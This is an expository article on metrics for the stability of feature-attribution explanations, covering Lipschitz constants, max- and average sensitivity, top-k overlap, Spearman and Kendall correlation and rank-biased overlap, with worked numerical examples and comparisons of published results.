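# Metrics for the stability and sensitivity of attribution explanations

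## What a stability score is made of

A machine-learning model usually computes a prediction through far more arithmetic than a person can follow. An attribution explanation summarizes that arithmetic by giving each input feature a number that represents its part in the prediction. The features might be the pixels in a photograph, or entries such as income and existing debt in a loan application. A stability score measures how much these numbers change when the input changes slightly. Researchers use stability scores to decide which explanation methods to trust, and their conclusions depend considerably on how they construct the score.

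A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number f(x), which for a classifier is usually its score for the predicted class. An attribution method takes the model and the input and returns a vector φ(x) = (φ₁, …, φ_d), with one importance score per feature. Features that pushed the prediction down can have negative scores. The vector is called an attribution map because, for images, people display the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

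### The methods

Nine methods turn up again and again in stability experiments. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe all of them and, for every one except guided backpropagation, give a formula in a common notation. In words:

- The gradient method scores a feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, often without its sign.
- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value.
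- Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input (a black image, say) to the real one, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but drops negative values at each ReLU, the common unit that turns negative numbers into zero.
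- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the features, keeping the total constant.
- DeepLIFT also runs the network on a reference input, and passes the difference between the two outputs back through the layers.
- LIME switches random groups of features off, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. The coefficients are the scores.
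- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory: let the features enter one at a time, and average the change each one causes over all possible orders.

These methods can give different attributions for the same prediction without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because each baseline compares the input with a different reference point. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Those assumptions also affect how a method's attributions change when the input changes.

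### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a unit, and the usual units are norms, which turn a vector of changes into one length. For a vector v:

- the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, |v₁| + … + |v_d|;
- the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(v₁² + … + v_d²);
- the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |vᵢ|.

The input change (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an l1 norm of 0.7, an l2 norm of 0.5 and an l-infinity norm of 0.4. The gap grows quickly with the number of features. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image changes by 0.01, the l-infinity norm is 0.01, the l2 norm is 2.24 and the l1 norm is about 502. A perturbation budget, the largest input change that a score allows, therefore means little without a specified norm. Many scores also use a norm to measure how far the attribution map has moved.

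### The question, and why anyone asks it

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, took a photograph of a dog that an image classifier labels "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308 and searched for a tiny alteration that would change the gradient map as much as possible. The altered photograph looks almost the same, and the classifier still labels it "bull mastiff", with probability 0.7307, but the two gradient maps look very different. How much may an explanation change when the input and the prediction barely change?

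They give two reasons for wanting an explanation to change little when the input changes slightly. First, to be valid around a point, an explanation should stay roughly constant near that point, whatever form it takes. Second, people often want to apply an explanation to nearby inputs as a simple substitute for the complicated model, and a stable explanation can approximately serve that purpose, at least close to the original input.

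Unstable explanations can cause practical problems, for example in medicine. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a heatmap to choose where to take a biopsy. If the heatmap highlights a different area on an indistinguishable image with the same diagnosis, the doctor has a problem even though the classifier was right both times. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with two patients who share symptoms, demographics and diagnosis, where a clinician would expect similar reasons behind the two predictions. Instability is also a security concern, because someone who can change the heatmap without changing the label can draw attention away from the features that matter.

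It would be too quick, though, to treat every large change as a fault in the method. Take a model that returns the larger of two features, f = max(x₁, x₂), and move the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01). The output goes from 1.00 to 1.01. The maps do this:

| Method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
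| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.500, 0.510) |

The gradient map changes completely, and it is correct at both points because the model does switch from one feature to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues trace much of the fragility of attributions in neural networks to this kind of geometry. A deep network is roughly piecewise linear, with very many boundaries between the pieces, and a small step across a boundary can sharply change the gradient's direction. SmoothGrad and Shapley values hardly change in this example because both take in the model's behaviour away from the exact input.

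Whether that is better depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, which differs from image to image. Someone debugging the model probably wants the map to show this noise, even though it is unstable. Someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the parts that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may even have to be more stable than the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore name no ideal value for stability and only compare methods with each other. Perfect stability cannot be the aim either, because a method that returns the same map for every input achieves it, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

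"Stability" can also mean consistency across repeated runs on the same input. LIME and many versions of SHAP draw random samples, so these runs can give different maps. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study this effect by running each method 50 times per input and checking how much of the feature ranking stays the same. SHAP was close to deterministic on two of their four datasets, and LIME's rankings were generally less reliable. Unless the tester fixes the random seed, a score for LIME's stability when the input changes will include some of this sampling noise.

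### Four choices inside every score

Building a stability score requires choosing which perturbed inputs to try, how to prepare the maps, how to compare two maps, and how to summarize many comparisons in one number. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, exposes most of these choices as separate settings of a single function. Papers often report only the name of the score, so readers have to guess these choices.

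Perturbed inputs can be random, found by a search or taken from real data. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shift every pixel up or down by a fixed amount. Their attacks have the same l-infinity limit but take up to 300 steps to change the attribution map as much as possible, and they keep only images that retain the original label. For a criminal-justice dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case with its actual neighbours among about 600 test cases, because small continuous changes mean little in categorical data. By default, Captum, a library of attribution methods and metrics, samples from an l-infinity ball, while Quantus adds Gaussian noise 200 times per input. Quantus also counts perturbations that change the prediction, unless the user turns on an option that voids the score when this happens.

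*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), a study of models that detect attacks in the network traffic of household and industrial devices, uses a stricter rule. It perturbs only nine continuous traffic statistics, with noise scaled to 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of its middle half). A perturbed input counts only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence moves by at most 0.05. A rule that checks only the label would also count an input whose confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.51. The stricter rule comes close to the question posed above, where the prediction hardly changes.

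The next component is how the attributions are prepared, including whether a score of −3 counts as the same importance as +3. If the tester takes absolute values, a feature that switches from supporting a prediction to opposing it with equal force does not register as a change. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and then divide each map by its sum, so that only relative importance can change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which evaluates explanations with Quantus, switches absolute values off for every metric except the stability one. In the Quantus documentation, the function's signature leaves normalization off by default, but the description of the same setting gives the default as on, so anyone who relies on the default needs to check what the code does.

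The tester then needs a way to compare two maps. One can measure the distance between them with a norm, measure the angle between them with cosine similarity, check whether the features keep their order, or check whether the same few features stay on top. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), l2 distance captures absolute drift in the scores, while cosine distance emphasizes shifts in relative importance. The choice can also depend on the type of data. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ranks for tables and uses structural similarity, a score designed for comparing pictures, for images.

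These comparisons can give very different impressions of the same maps. Tolay used a version of SHAP to explain the predictions of XGBoost, a widely used model that adds up many small decision trees. For the median perturbation, cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.997, which looks like near-perfect stability. The median overlap of the top five features, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.667. That means the lists shared four features, so an analyst who reads only the top five would see that one had been replaced.

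The last component is the summary, which reduces the distances from all the perturbations to one number. Suppose five perturbations move a map by distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The maximum is 6, the mean is 2, and the share of perturbations that moved the map by no more than 2 is 80%. Yeh and colleagues use the maximum, which suits someone worried about the worst case, though with random sampling it is only the worst case among the inputs tried. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* uses the mean, which is closer to what a user would meet under ordinary noise. Khan and colleagues use the probability that two inputs within a given radius get maps whose distance is at most a chosen multiple of the distance between the inputs.

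Changing only the summary statistic can reverse a stability ranking. Tolay measured the relative l1 change in the maps for a single decision tree and for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote). The median over all perturbations was 0.037 for the tree and 0.045 for the forest, so the tree looks more stable. When Tolay instead averaged the changes for each original input and then took the mean over inputs, the tree had 0.162 and the forest 0.097, so the forest looks more stable. Most of the tree's explanations barely moved, but some moved a lot, and those large changes raise the mean much more than the median.

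### Four maps to compare

A small example helps distinguish the choices. A model has five features, and an attribution method gives one input the map a. Three slightly different inputs with practically the same prediction get the maps b, c and d.

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (original) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| b | 15 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
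| c | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| d | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Map b multiplies every score in map a by 1.5. Map c swaps the scores of features 2 and 4. Map d lowers the score of feature 1 from 10 to 7 and changes nothing else. Readers may want to judge by eye which of the three has changed most before computing any score.

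## Lipschitz constants, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

The most direct way to compare maps b, c and d is to measure how far each is from the original map a, without rescaling any of them. Map b differs from a by (5, 3, 2.5, 2, 0.5), map c by (0, −2, 0, 2, 0) and map d by (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0).

| Map | l2 distance from a | l1 distance from a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b (every score times 1.5) | 6.67 | 13 |
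| c (scores of features 2 and 4 swapped) | 2.83 | 4 |
| d (score of feature 1 lowered) | 3.00 | 3 |

c looks the most stable by l2 distance, and b by far the least. Readers who judged by eye may well have put b first, because it keeps every feature's share of the total, while in c feature 4 overtakes feature 2 for second place. The ranking also depends on the norm. One change of 3 is larger than two changes of 2 under the l2 norm but smaller under the l1 norm, so d ranks ahead of c by l1 distance.

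A distance between maps also doesn't account for how far the input moved. Suppose the inputs for b, c and d are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.05 away from the original input. Dividing each l2 distance by the matching input distance gives 66.7 for b, 141.4 for c and 60 for d, so c is now the least stable of the three. Explanation continuity and the local Lipschitz constant divide by the input distance, but max-sensitivity and average sensitivity do not. The scores also differ in which inputs they compare, and DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats that as the main distinction in its catalogue of such metrics.

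### Explanation continuity

Montavon, Samek and Müller start from a simple requirement in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017): if two data points are nearly equivalent, the explanations of their predictions should be nearly equivalent too. They assume that the model itself is continuous. To measure how badly a method fails, they look for the largest ratio anywhere in the input domain:

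continuity score = max over all x ≠ x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The score divides the l1 distance between attribution maps by the l2 distance between inputs. Despite the metric's name, a lower score is better.

Their example is the function f = max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section, with positive inputs. There, the gradient map flipped from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an l1 change of 2, when the input changed by 0.02, so the ratio is 100. Two points on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ can be arbitrarily close together and their maps still differ by 2, so the gradient's continuity score is infinite.

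LRP behaves differently here, and the reason lies in the network that computes the function. Montavon and colleagues write it as

f = max(0, ½·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½·max(0, x₁ + x₂)).

At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00. The unit for x₁ − x₂ contributes 0.005, all of which their version of LRP assigns to feature 1. The unit for x₁ + x₂ contributes the other 0.995, which LRP divides in proportion to the two inputs, so the map is (0.505, 0.495). At (1.00, 1.01) the same calculation gives (0.500, 0.510). The l1 change in the map is 0.02 and the ratio is 1. The credit that switches between features shrinks to zero at the line x₁ = x₂, so the map has no jump there. For this function and positive inputs, the ratio for LRP never exceeds √2.

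Another test used a real network, a classifier of handwritten digits. As a "2" moved from left to right across the image, the classifier's output changed fairly little, but the total scores in each quarter of the image varied strongly for the gradient-based methods. Only LRP's totals changed reasonably smoothly. Some change is appropriate because the digit crosses from one quarter into another, so the relevant difference is whether the totals change suddenly or gradually.

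The continuity score gives one number for a model and an attribution method, so a single bad pair of points anywhere in the domain determines the result. The score therefore helps little in deciding whether to trust the explanation of one particular prediction.

### The local Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. The usual definition covers the whole input space. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider that unsuitable for explanations, since nobody expects very different inputs to have similar ones. They therefore fix the input x that they want to explain and search only a small ball of radius ε around it:

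L(x) = max over x′ with 0 < ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

Their experiments use ε = 0.1. The published formula has "argmax" instead of "max", which would return the worst input rather than the worst ratio, but their discussion shows that they mean the ratio. Unlike the continuity score, this metric gives each input its own score and measures the change in the map with the l2 norm.

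This continuous form allows any x′ in the ball. For the criminal-justice data mentioned earlier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a second form, which takes the maximum only over dataset points x′ within ε of x. This second form is trivial to compute because there are finitely many candidates, while the continuous form requires a search.

They describe the dataset form as weaker, and it does miss any jump between data points. It also depends on how densely the data cover the region. An isolated input may have no neighbour within ε, and then it has no score. Adding test data can raise existing scores but not lower them, because each score is a maximum over neighbours. Scores for two methods are therefore comparable only if they come from the same data points.

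### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest distance that the map can move while the input stays within the perturbation budget r:

max-sensitivity(x, r) = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over random perturbations δ:

average sensitivity(x) = E[ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ]

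This second formula follows *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), where δ is small zero-mean noise, usually Gaussian or uniform. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so its standard deviation replaces a strict limit on the size of δ.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses a stricter definition of a neighbour, which must be an actual data point within r of x and have the same model output as x. In their experiments, Bhatt et al. compare each test point's map with the maps of the training points within the radius, and compute the largest and mean distances. Two papers can therefore both report an "average sensitivity" when one compared real cases with the same prediction and the other compared noisy copies, some of which the model may classify differently.

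### How the scores limit each other

The local Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on max-sensitivity. Take any input y within the budget, other than x itself, and write the map change as a ratio times a distance:

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ = ( ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ ) × ‖y − x‖ ≤ L(x) × r

The ratio is at most L(x) by definition, if L(x) covers the same ball, and the distance is at most r. Since this holds for every y in the ball, it holds for the worst one. If the random perturbations also stay inside the ball, their mean cannot exceed the maximum, so

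average sensitivity ≤ max-sensitivity ≤ r × L(x).

To bound max-sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant, both must measure input changes in the same norm. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues use an l-infinity budget, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide by l2 distance. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 moves the input by 2.8 in l2 distance, so the bound is 2.8 × L(x), which is 28 times the 0.1 × L(x) obtained by using the l-infinity budget directly.

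If an explanation changes at a constant rate, the Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity can be calculated from each other. The function f(x) = x² has gradient 2x, so the ratio of explanation change to input change is 2 everywhere, and with a radius of r = 0.1 the max-sensitivity is r × L = 0.2. Otherwise, max-sensitivity doesn't show how far the input moved to produce the change. An explanation that changes by 1 after a step of 0.001 gets the same score as one that changes by 1 only at the full radius. A max-sensitivity of 1 with r = 0.1 means that L(x) is at least 10, but it could also be 10,000 or infinite.

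The running example shows the same loss. With r = 0.10 and only the three perturbed inputs to compare, the max-sensitivity is 6.67 (from map b) and the largest ratio is 141.4 (from map c), so the ceiling is 14.1. Which perturbation counts as the worst therefore depends on the score used.

The Lipschitz constant of a gradient map bounds the model's curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. Yeh and colleagues show that if the matrix of second derivatives has norm at most H throughout a ball of radius r, the gradient map changes by at most H × r from its value at the center. A ReLU network's curvature has no such limit where its units switch on or off.

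### The ReLU example

The function f(x) = max(0, x), a single ReLU, has gradient 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. At x = 0.01 with a budget of 0.1, the allowed inputs run from −0.09 to 0.11. Only the negative inputs have a gradient different from the one at x. The difference is 1, and the closest of these inputs are barely more than 0.01 away. The ratio of gradient change to input distance can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1/0.01 = 100, even though the output only falls from 0.01 to 0.

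The same reasoning gives the other rows below. The last column assumes the tester draws inputs uniformly from the allowed range, so average sensitivity is the share of that range below zero.

| x | Local Lipschitz constant | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 1 | 0.495 |

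The ratio grows tenfold as x falls from 0.01 to 0.001, while max-sensitivity stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues regard this growth as a drawback. They point out that the local Lipschitz constant can be unbounded for gradient explanations of ReLU networks, while max-sensitivity is finite whenever the attribution scores are bounded. They argue that sampling therefore estimates max-sensitivity more robustly.

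The growth also makes the ratio hard to average over a test set. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The ratio at each one is 1/x, and the mean of 1/x over that range is infinite. A finite sample has a finite mean, but the few inputs closest to zero largely determine it, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. The median, which is 20 here, avoids this problem. So does counting how often the ratio stays below a chosen limit, as Khan and colleagues do.

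The largest ratios can also depend on details too fine to matter in practice. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per pixel, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change to a pixel is about 0.004. The ratio of 1000 at x = 0.001 relies on a smaller step than that, and on the sharp corner of the ReLU. The smooth curve log(1 + e^(100x))/100 never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.007, but it reduces the ratio at x = 0.001 from 1000 to about 25. Max-sensitivity with r = 0.1 falls only from 1 to 0.52.

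The ratio is still useful because, in this example, its inverse is the distance to the switching point, which is 0.01 for the first input and 0.001 for the second. If measurement error can shift x by up to 0.005, it can change the second input's explanation but not the first's. Max-sensitivity with a budget of 0.1 gives both inputs the same score. Lowering the budget to 0.005 gives 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, but choosing that budget requires some idea of how large the error will be.

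So the growth can be informative or a defect, depending on how the metric is used. Max-sensitivity at a realistic perturbation radius is probably safer for comparing methods over many inputs. The ratio is more helpful for examining a single input, especially when nobody knows how much noise to expect.

### When the maximum and the mean disagree

The inputs x = 0.09 and x = 0.001 in the table both have a max-sensitivity of 1, because for each some allowed perturbation overturns the map. Only the average sensitivity reflects how often this happens, which is for 5% of perturbations at the first input and about half at the second.

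Average sensitivity can hide a rare failure. If 999 perturbations move an attribution map by 0.1 and one moves it by 5, the mean is about 0.105, but an attacker will look for the perturbation that moves it by 5.

This difference can change which method looks better. Decker and colleagues measured both scores on five image classifiers for several gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, which takes the mean of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

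| Network | Average, SmoothGrad | Average, VarGrad | Maximum, SmoothGrad | Maximum, VarGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.784 | 0.599 | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| AlexNet | 0.622 | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.914 |
| ResNet18 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.898 | 0.829 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.858 | 0.747 | 0.992 | 1.183 |
| MLPMixer | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.739 | 0.910 |

VarGrad has lower average sensitivity than SmoothGrad on all five networks, but SmoothGrad has lower max-sensitivity on four of them. SmoothGrad's maximum is about 1.15 to 1.17 times its average, while VarGrad's is 1.5 to 1.64 times its average. VarGrad's maps usually change less than SmoothGrad's but occasionally change a lot. This pattern is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, since it repeats across all five networks.

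Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found a larger reversal, though their figures need some caution. They compared LIME with Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records how much the output changes. Among their most accurate models, and for inputs that every model classified correctly, Feature Ablation had a lower average sensitivity than LIME (0.078 against 0.374) but a higher max-sensitivity (1.483 against 0.344).

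However, LIME's maximum of 0.344 is smaller than its average of 0.374. A set's maximum cannot be below its mean, so the two scores must come from different random draws or different settings, which makes the exact comparison unreliable. The nineteenfold gap for Feature Ablation is at least plausible, because two of the three model types in the study consist of decision trees. Most small input changes cross none of a tree's thresholds and leave its output unchanged, but occasionally one crosses a threshold and shifts the output abruptly.

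Bhatt and colleagues report a much smaller reversal on a census dataset. Gradient times input has a higher maximum than DeepLIFT, 0.086 against 0.074, but a lower average, 0.071 against 0.074. These figures are means over ten runs, reported without their spread, so the 0.003 gap between the averages could easily be noise.

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity do not usually rank methods in opposite orders. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on models that process documents such as forms and receipts, and the two scores ranked the methods similarly. However, the study averaged each method's rank over many combinations of dataset and model, which would hide reversals in individual settings, and it included neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad. Still, if one method is far more stable than another, both scores will usually show it. They are more likely to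 disagree when the methods' average sensitivities are close, or when only one method has rare large jumps. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra computation, since they can be calculated from the same perturbations.

### Why no value is acceptable everywhere

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratios unitless, but the values still depend on how the data are scaled, so there is no general threshold such as "below 0.5 is stable". Suppose a tester stores pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 and adjusts the model to match. The model and its explanations are no more stable than before, but the ratios fall. Integrated gradients gives the same map, because its scores are in units of the model's output, but the input distances are 255 times larger, so the ratio is 255 times smaller. For the gradient method, the scores also shrink by a factor of 255, so the ratio falls by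 a factor of 65,025.

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity also depend on the scale of the model's output. If a model returns percentages instead of probabilities, its gradients are 100 times larger, and so are both scores. Scaling every attribution map to unit length first removes this dependence, but the scores still depend on the perturbation radius, and a suitable radius varies with the data. Bhatt and colleagues used radii of 0.2, 2 and 4 on their three tabular datasets.

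Even within one paper, scores with the same label may not be comparable. Yeh and colleagues report the max-sensitivity of gradient times input on handwritten digits as 0.56 in one table and 2.32 in another, both for normally trained networks. They state that they scale maps to unit length, but two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so at least the 2.32 figure must come from different settings. It therefore makes sense to compare methods on the same model and inputs, with the same norm, scaling and budget.

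Even a score of zero is not necessarily good, since the constant map mentioned earlier gets zero on all four scores. Yeh and colleagues therefore also require low infidelity, so the map must predict how the model's output changes.

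## Top-k overlap and rank correlation

Map b in the running example is the least stable by distance because every score in it is 1.5 times the corresponding score in map a. But its features are in the same order, and many readers of attribution maps look only at the order, or only at the top few features. Rank-based scores measure how much of that order remains after a perturbation, without using the sizes of the attribution scores.

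Ignoring attribution sizes also removes one of the scaling problems described above, because expressing a model's output as percentages instead of probabilities does not change the ranks.

### Top-k overlap

Let T(x) be the set of the k features with the highest scores in the map for input x. Top-k overlap is the share of this set that remains after the perturbation:

top-k overlap = |T(x) ∩ T(x′)| / k

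The top two features are 1 and 2 in map a but 1 and 4 in map c, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5. The top three are 1, 2 and 3 in map a and 1, 4 and 3 in map c, so the top-3 overlap is 0.67.

Some papers, including Tolay's, instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set. An overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard index of o/(2 − o), so map c gets 0.33 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 3. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which measure each paper uses.

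Neither version depends on the order within the top k. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes some stricter variants, including rank agreement, which counts only top features that keep their exact rank, and sign agreement, which counts only those that keep their sign. Sign agreement is useful when the tester ranks features by absolute score, because a feature that flips from +3 to −3 keeps its place in the ranking. Top-k overlap also does not account for where pixels are, so a heatmap that shifts sideways by one pixel can lose much of its overlap. The LENS scores address this problem.

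### Spearman and Kendall correlation

Rank correlation uses the whole map. Write Rᵢ for the rank of feature i in the original map and R′ᵢ for its rank after the perturbation. If no two features have the same score, the two usual formulas are

Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1))

Kendall = (C − D) / (d(d − 1)/2)

where d is the number of features, C is the number of feature pairs that keep their order and D is the number that reverse it. Both scores are 1 for the same order, −1 for the opposite order and 0 on average for two unrelated orders.

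In map c, features 2 and 4 each move by two places. The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Three of the ten pairs reverse (2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4) and seven stay in order, so Kendall is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

| Map | Top-2 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b (every score times 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c (scores of features 2 and 4 swapped) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
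| d (score of feature 1 lowered) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Map c was the closest of the three to a by l2 distance, but it is the only one that differs from a under these metrics. Map d gets perfect scores even though feature 1 drops from 10 to 7. Feature 1 could drop to 6.01, barely above feature 2, without changing any number in the table.

Spearman squares the differences in rank, so features that move a long way affect it most. Kendall is more sensitive to small local swaps. If only features 2 and 3 of map a traded places, Spearman would be 0.9 and Kendall 0.8. Because of this sensitivity, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses Kendall for the stability of single explanations and keeps Spearman for overall trends.

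### Rank-biased overlap

Spearman and Kendall treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, and top-k overlap has a sharp cutoff at k. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed for comparing search results, is a compromise. It averages the top-k overlap over every k, with weights that shrink as k grows:

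RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵏ⁻¹ × (top-k overlap), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks. Map c has overlaps of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1 at depths 1 to 5. If every deeper overlap counts as 1, its RBO is 0.93 for p = 0.9 and 0.83 for p = 0.5.

If the tester stops the rank-biased overlap sum at the end of the list, two identical lists of five features score 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 for p = 0.9 instead of 1. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, note that people normally report a version that extrapolates beyond the end of the list.

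RBO is especially convenient for text because it can compare lists that contain different features. When a word in a sentence is replaced, it cannot appear in the new explanation, and the plain formulas for Spearman and Kendall do not cover this case. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) chose RBO in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* partly for this reason and partly because they wanted a move from rank 1 to rank 10 to count more than a move from 10 to 20.

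The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference in practice. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn. The similarity between the LIME explanations before and after these changes ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures.

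The 0.10 is labelled "Kendall", but its formula counts the positions at which the two lists differ, which is a much harsher test. If two rankings of six features differ only by swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth, no position matches and the similarity is 0. Only three of the 15 pairs have reversed, however, so the Kendall correlation is 0.6. The same paper reports that attacks on LIME succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases when this measure defined success, and concludes that Kendall is too sensitive for the purpose. That conclusion holds for the count of mismatched positions but is weak evidence about Kendall correlation.

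### When overlap and Spearman contradict each other

Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman correlation because attribution methods rank every feature, and top-k overlap because often only the most important features matter to the reader. For large maps, the two metrics can give opposite results. In a 28 × 28 image, for example, Spearman correlation compares the ranks of all 784 pixels, while top-k overlap with k = 100 compares only which pixels are in the top 100.

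In the first case, the top 100 pixels keep their exact ranks and the other 684 end up in random order. The top-100 overlap is 1. For Spearman, only the 684 shuffled pixels contribute to the sum of squared differences. The expected sum for a random shuffle of m items is m(m² − 1)/6, since that is the value that makes Spearman 0 for those items on their own. Putting it into the formula gives

expected Spearman = 1 − 684(684² − 1) / (784(784² − 1)) = 1 − 0.664 ≈ 0.34.

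In the second case, the pixels at ranks 1 to 100 trade places with those at ranks 101 to 200, in order, and nothing else moves. The top-100 overlap is 0. Each of 200 pixels has moved by 100 places, so the sum of squared differences is 200 × 100² = 2,000,000, and

Spearman = 1 − 6 × 2,000,000 / (784(784² − 1)) = 1 − 0.025 ≈ 0.975.

| Change to the ranking | Top-100 overlap | Spearman | Kendall | RBO, p = 0.9 |
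| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 100 fixed, other 684 shuffled | 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Ranks 1–100 and 101–200 trade places | 0 | 0.975 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

Top-k overlap gives the right answer for someone who sees only the 100 brightest pixels of the heatmap, since they would notice no change in the first case and an entirely new picture in the second. But the result depends heavily on k. In the second case, the overlap rises from 0 at k = 100 to 0.67 at k = 150 and 1 at k = 200. Spearman has no such cutoff, but on an image it mostly reflects the order of the many low-scoring pixels, which may be little more than noise.

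Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, report a result that resembles the first case. They ranked the sensors in a synthetic vehicle dataset by importance and repeated the ranking on 100 random resamples of the rows. The Kendall correlation was only 0.22 over the full list but 0.98 over the top eight sensors, which were the same every time. These figures measure how a ranking for the whole dataset varies with the sample. They are not stability scores in the sense used here, because they do not compare explanations of an input before and after it is perturbed.

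They are also inconsistent with each other. The dataset has 20 sensors and therefore 190 pairs. Of these, 28 are within the top eight and 96 combine a top-eight sensor with one of the other 12. All 96 must keep their order if the top-eight set never changes. If the 28 also keep theirs, the full Kendall correlation would be about 0.30 even if the remaining 66 pairs all reversed, and about 0.65 with a random tail. The full-list figure must come from a different calculation or a longer list. The pattern is quite possible in a longer list, since 68 features with a fixed top eight and a random tail would have an expected Kendall correlation of 0.22.

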